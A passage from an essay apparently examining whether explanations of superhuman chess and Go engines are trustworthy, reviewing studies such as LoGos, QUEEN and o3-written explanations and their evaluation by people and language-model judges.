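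Professionals would certainly spot ordinary blunders better than GPT-5.4. But they would have more trouble if the bad moves were subtle and they believed an engine had chosen them. An experimenter could show a professional 40 quiet Go moves, half KataGo's first choices and half moves that lose three points, and say that KataGo played them all. If the professional gave equally confident reasons for both kinds, those reasons would be little evidence of understanding.

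The experimenter could also tell a second group of professionals that the same moves came from amateurs. Some difference between the groups would be reasonable, since a strong engine's choice is evidence that a move is good. But the label should affect how good they think the move is, not what they think it does on the board. If professionals see "influence" in a stone when told that KataGo played it, and "overreach" when told that an amateur did, their explanations are based on the label rather than the position.

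### With the engine running

Former world champion Viswanathan Anand said in a 2026 interview that people can still disagree with chess engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". The remark appears in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, a study of engine explanations by Cui, Ling and Ng (2026).

A player with an engine at hand can try every move that looks better and see what goes wrong. This is a form of understanding, but the player depends on the engine for much of it. In the bishop puzzle from the AlphaZero teaching study, White plays 9.Bg5 to provoke 9...h6 and only then moves the bishop to e3. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives a reason a player could remember. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push a pawn to f5 with a good position. With Black's pawn on h6, the push to f5 is weaker.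 The post's other justification is the queen sacrifice, which a player must calculate precisely.

Most players could use the idea about ...f5 in another game, but few could judge the queen sacrifice there without an engine, because whether it works depends on one pawn move. An expert who has seen both lines on a screen can easily feel they understand the move completely.

Cui and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people play better. Thirty university students solved puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics with no explanation, with the book's solution, or with a description that OpenAI's model o3 wrote from Stockfish's best lines. In one version, the opponent always played Stockfish's preferred reply. In the other, the program tried up to three replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst. Each score is Stockfish's estimate of the student's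 chance of winning from the final position.

| Explanation | Opponent plays the expected reply | Opponent plays the most awkward reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% |
| From the book | 57% | 53% |
| From o3 | 60% | 51% |
| (Perfect play) | 72% | 72% |

Both explanations helped, but the benefit of o3's fell from 15 percentage points to about eight when the opponent left the expected line, so some of what the students had gained was a list of moves to follow. The book's solutions held up a little better, perhaps because a human author knows which wrong moves a reader will wonder about. But the gaps between the two explanations are only two or three points, and scores had a standard deviation of about 12, so their order could be due to chance.

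The same study suggests that naming an idea is not enough. When o3 had to solve a different set of puzzles itself, it scored 61 percent with a list of the relevant themes, such as a fork or an exposed king, and 62 percent without one. When given Stockfish's main lines, it scored 85 percent. The themes did help a weaker model, so they can help a player who wouldn't otherwise have thought of them. But when a grandmaster says that an engine's move "gains space", other grandmasters would usually have considered that anyway.

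### Programs that explain moves in words

Dharna and colleagues write that learning from superhuman models is easier than ever because models can now explain their reasoning in English. They cite *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a language model, LoGos, to choose Go moves and discuss them. But LoGos plays at roughly professional level, so it is not superhuman, and it explains its own moves rather than KataGo's.

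LoGos was trained on 100,000 human commentaries and ten million positions analysed by KataGo. Further training rewarded it for choosing a move that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating that move's win rate accurately. The reward did not depend on whether its explanation was true. Ma and colleagues then asked several top amateurs to check the results.

| | Explanation correct | Ambiguous | Incorrect |
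|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move | 121 | 60 | 37 |
| Incorrect move | 4 | 1 | 3 |

LoGos chose a correct move in 218 of 226 cases, but the amateurs accepted its explanation for only 121 of those 218. They also accepted its explanation for four of the eight incorrect moves, a similar proportion. Eight cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, but we would expect this result if the explanations had little to do with whether the move was good. Many of the ambiguous explanations were phrases like "establishing strong positional influence", which fit a large share of opening moves.

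In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to the internal activations of a Leela Chess Zero network. Their system, QUEEN, plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and writes out its reasons and the moves it expects. Stockfish found no serious mistake in 97 percent of QUEEN's first moves in ordinary positions and in 67 percent of its complete lines.

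Bhaskar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade QUEEN's prose, but nobody checked it against the board in the same way. QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly, while Sol gave its own explanations 3.61, the highest mark of the five systems. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that an invented idea can survive QUEEN's training, because each round of explanations builds on the previous one. QUEEN is also a poor guide to how Leela chooses moves. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54 percent of the time.

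A language model's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Hebbar and colleagues split chess commentaries into separate claims and had GPT-5.4 check them with chess tools. They found 451 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. An earlier automatic judge, which used a language model without board-checking tools, gave a third of these at least four out of five for relevance. The newer method also misses errors. Four human players reviewed a sample and agreed between 14 and 57 percent of the time when it accepted a claim.

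Checking the facts in an explanation also doesn't supply the main idea behind the move. With access to chess tools, GPT-5.4's share of false statements fell from 22 to 9 percent, but it still covered only 44 percent of the points human annotators made about the same moves. The annotators may have missed good points too, so 100 percent isn't a reasonable expectation.

Press and Golubev's near misses are a stricter test because they catch rules that just happen to fit the examples. The method also works for Go, where the best model averaged 0.31 out of 1, about the same as in chess.

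They also tested whether rules that survive the near misses help predict an engine's choices. They built simple chess evaluators from sets of ten rules and asked each one to choose between a line that began with Stockfish's best move and one that began with a weaker move. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. The titled players who compared explanations also seem to have some sense of this quality. On questions where they all agreed, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation 78 percent of the time, but because there were only 71 such choices, the true figure could be anywhere from 53 to 95 percent.
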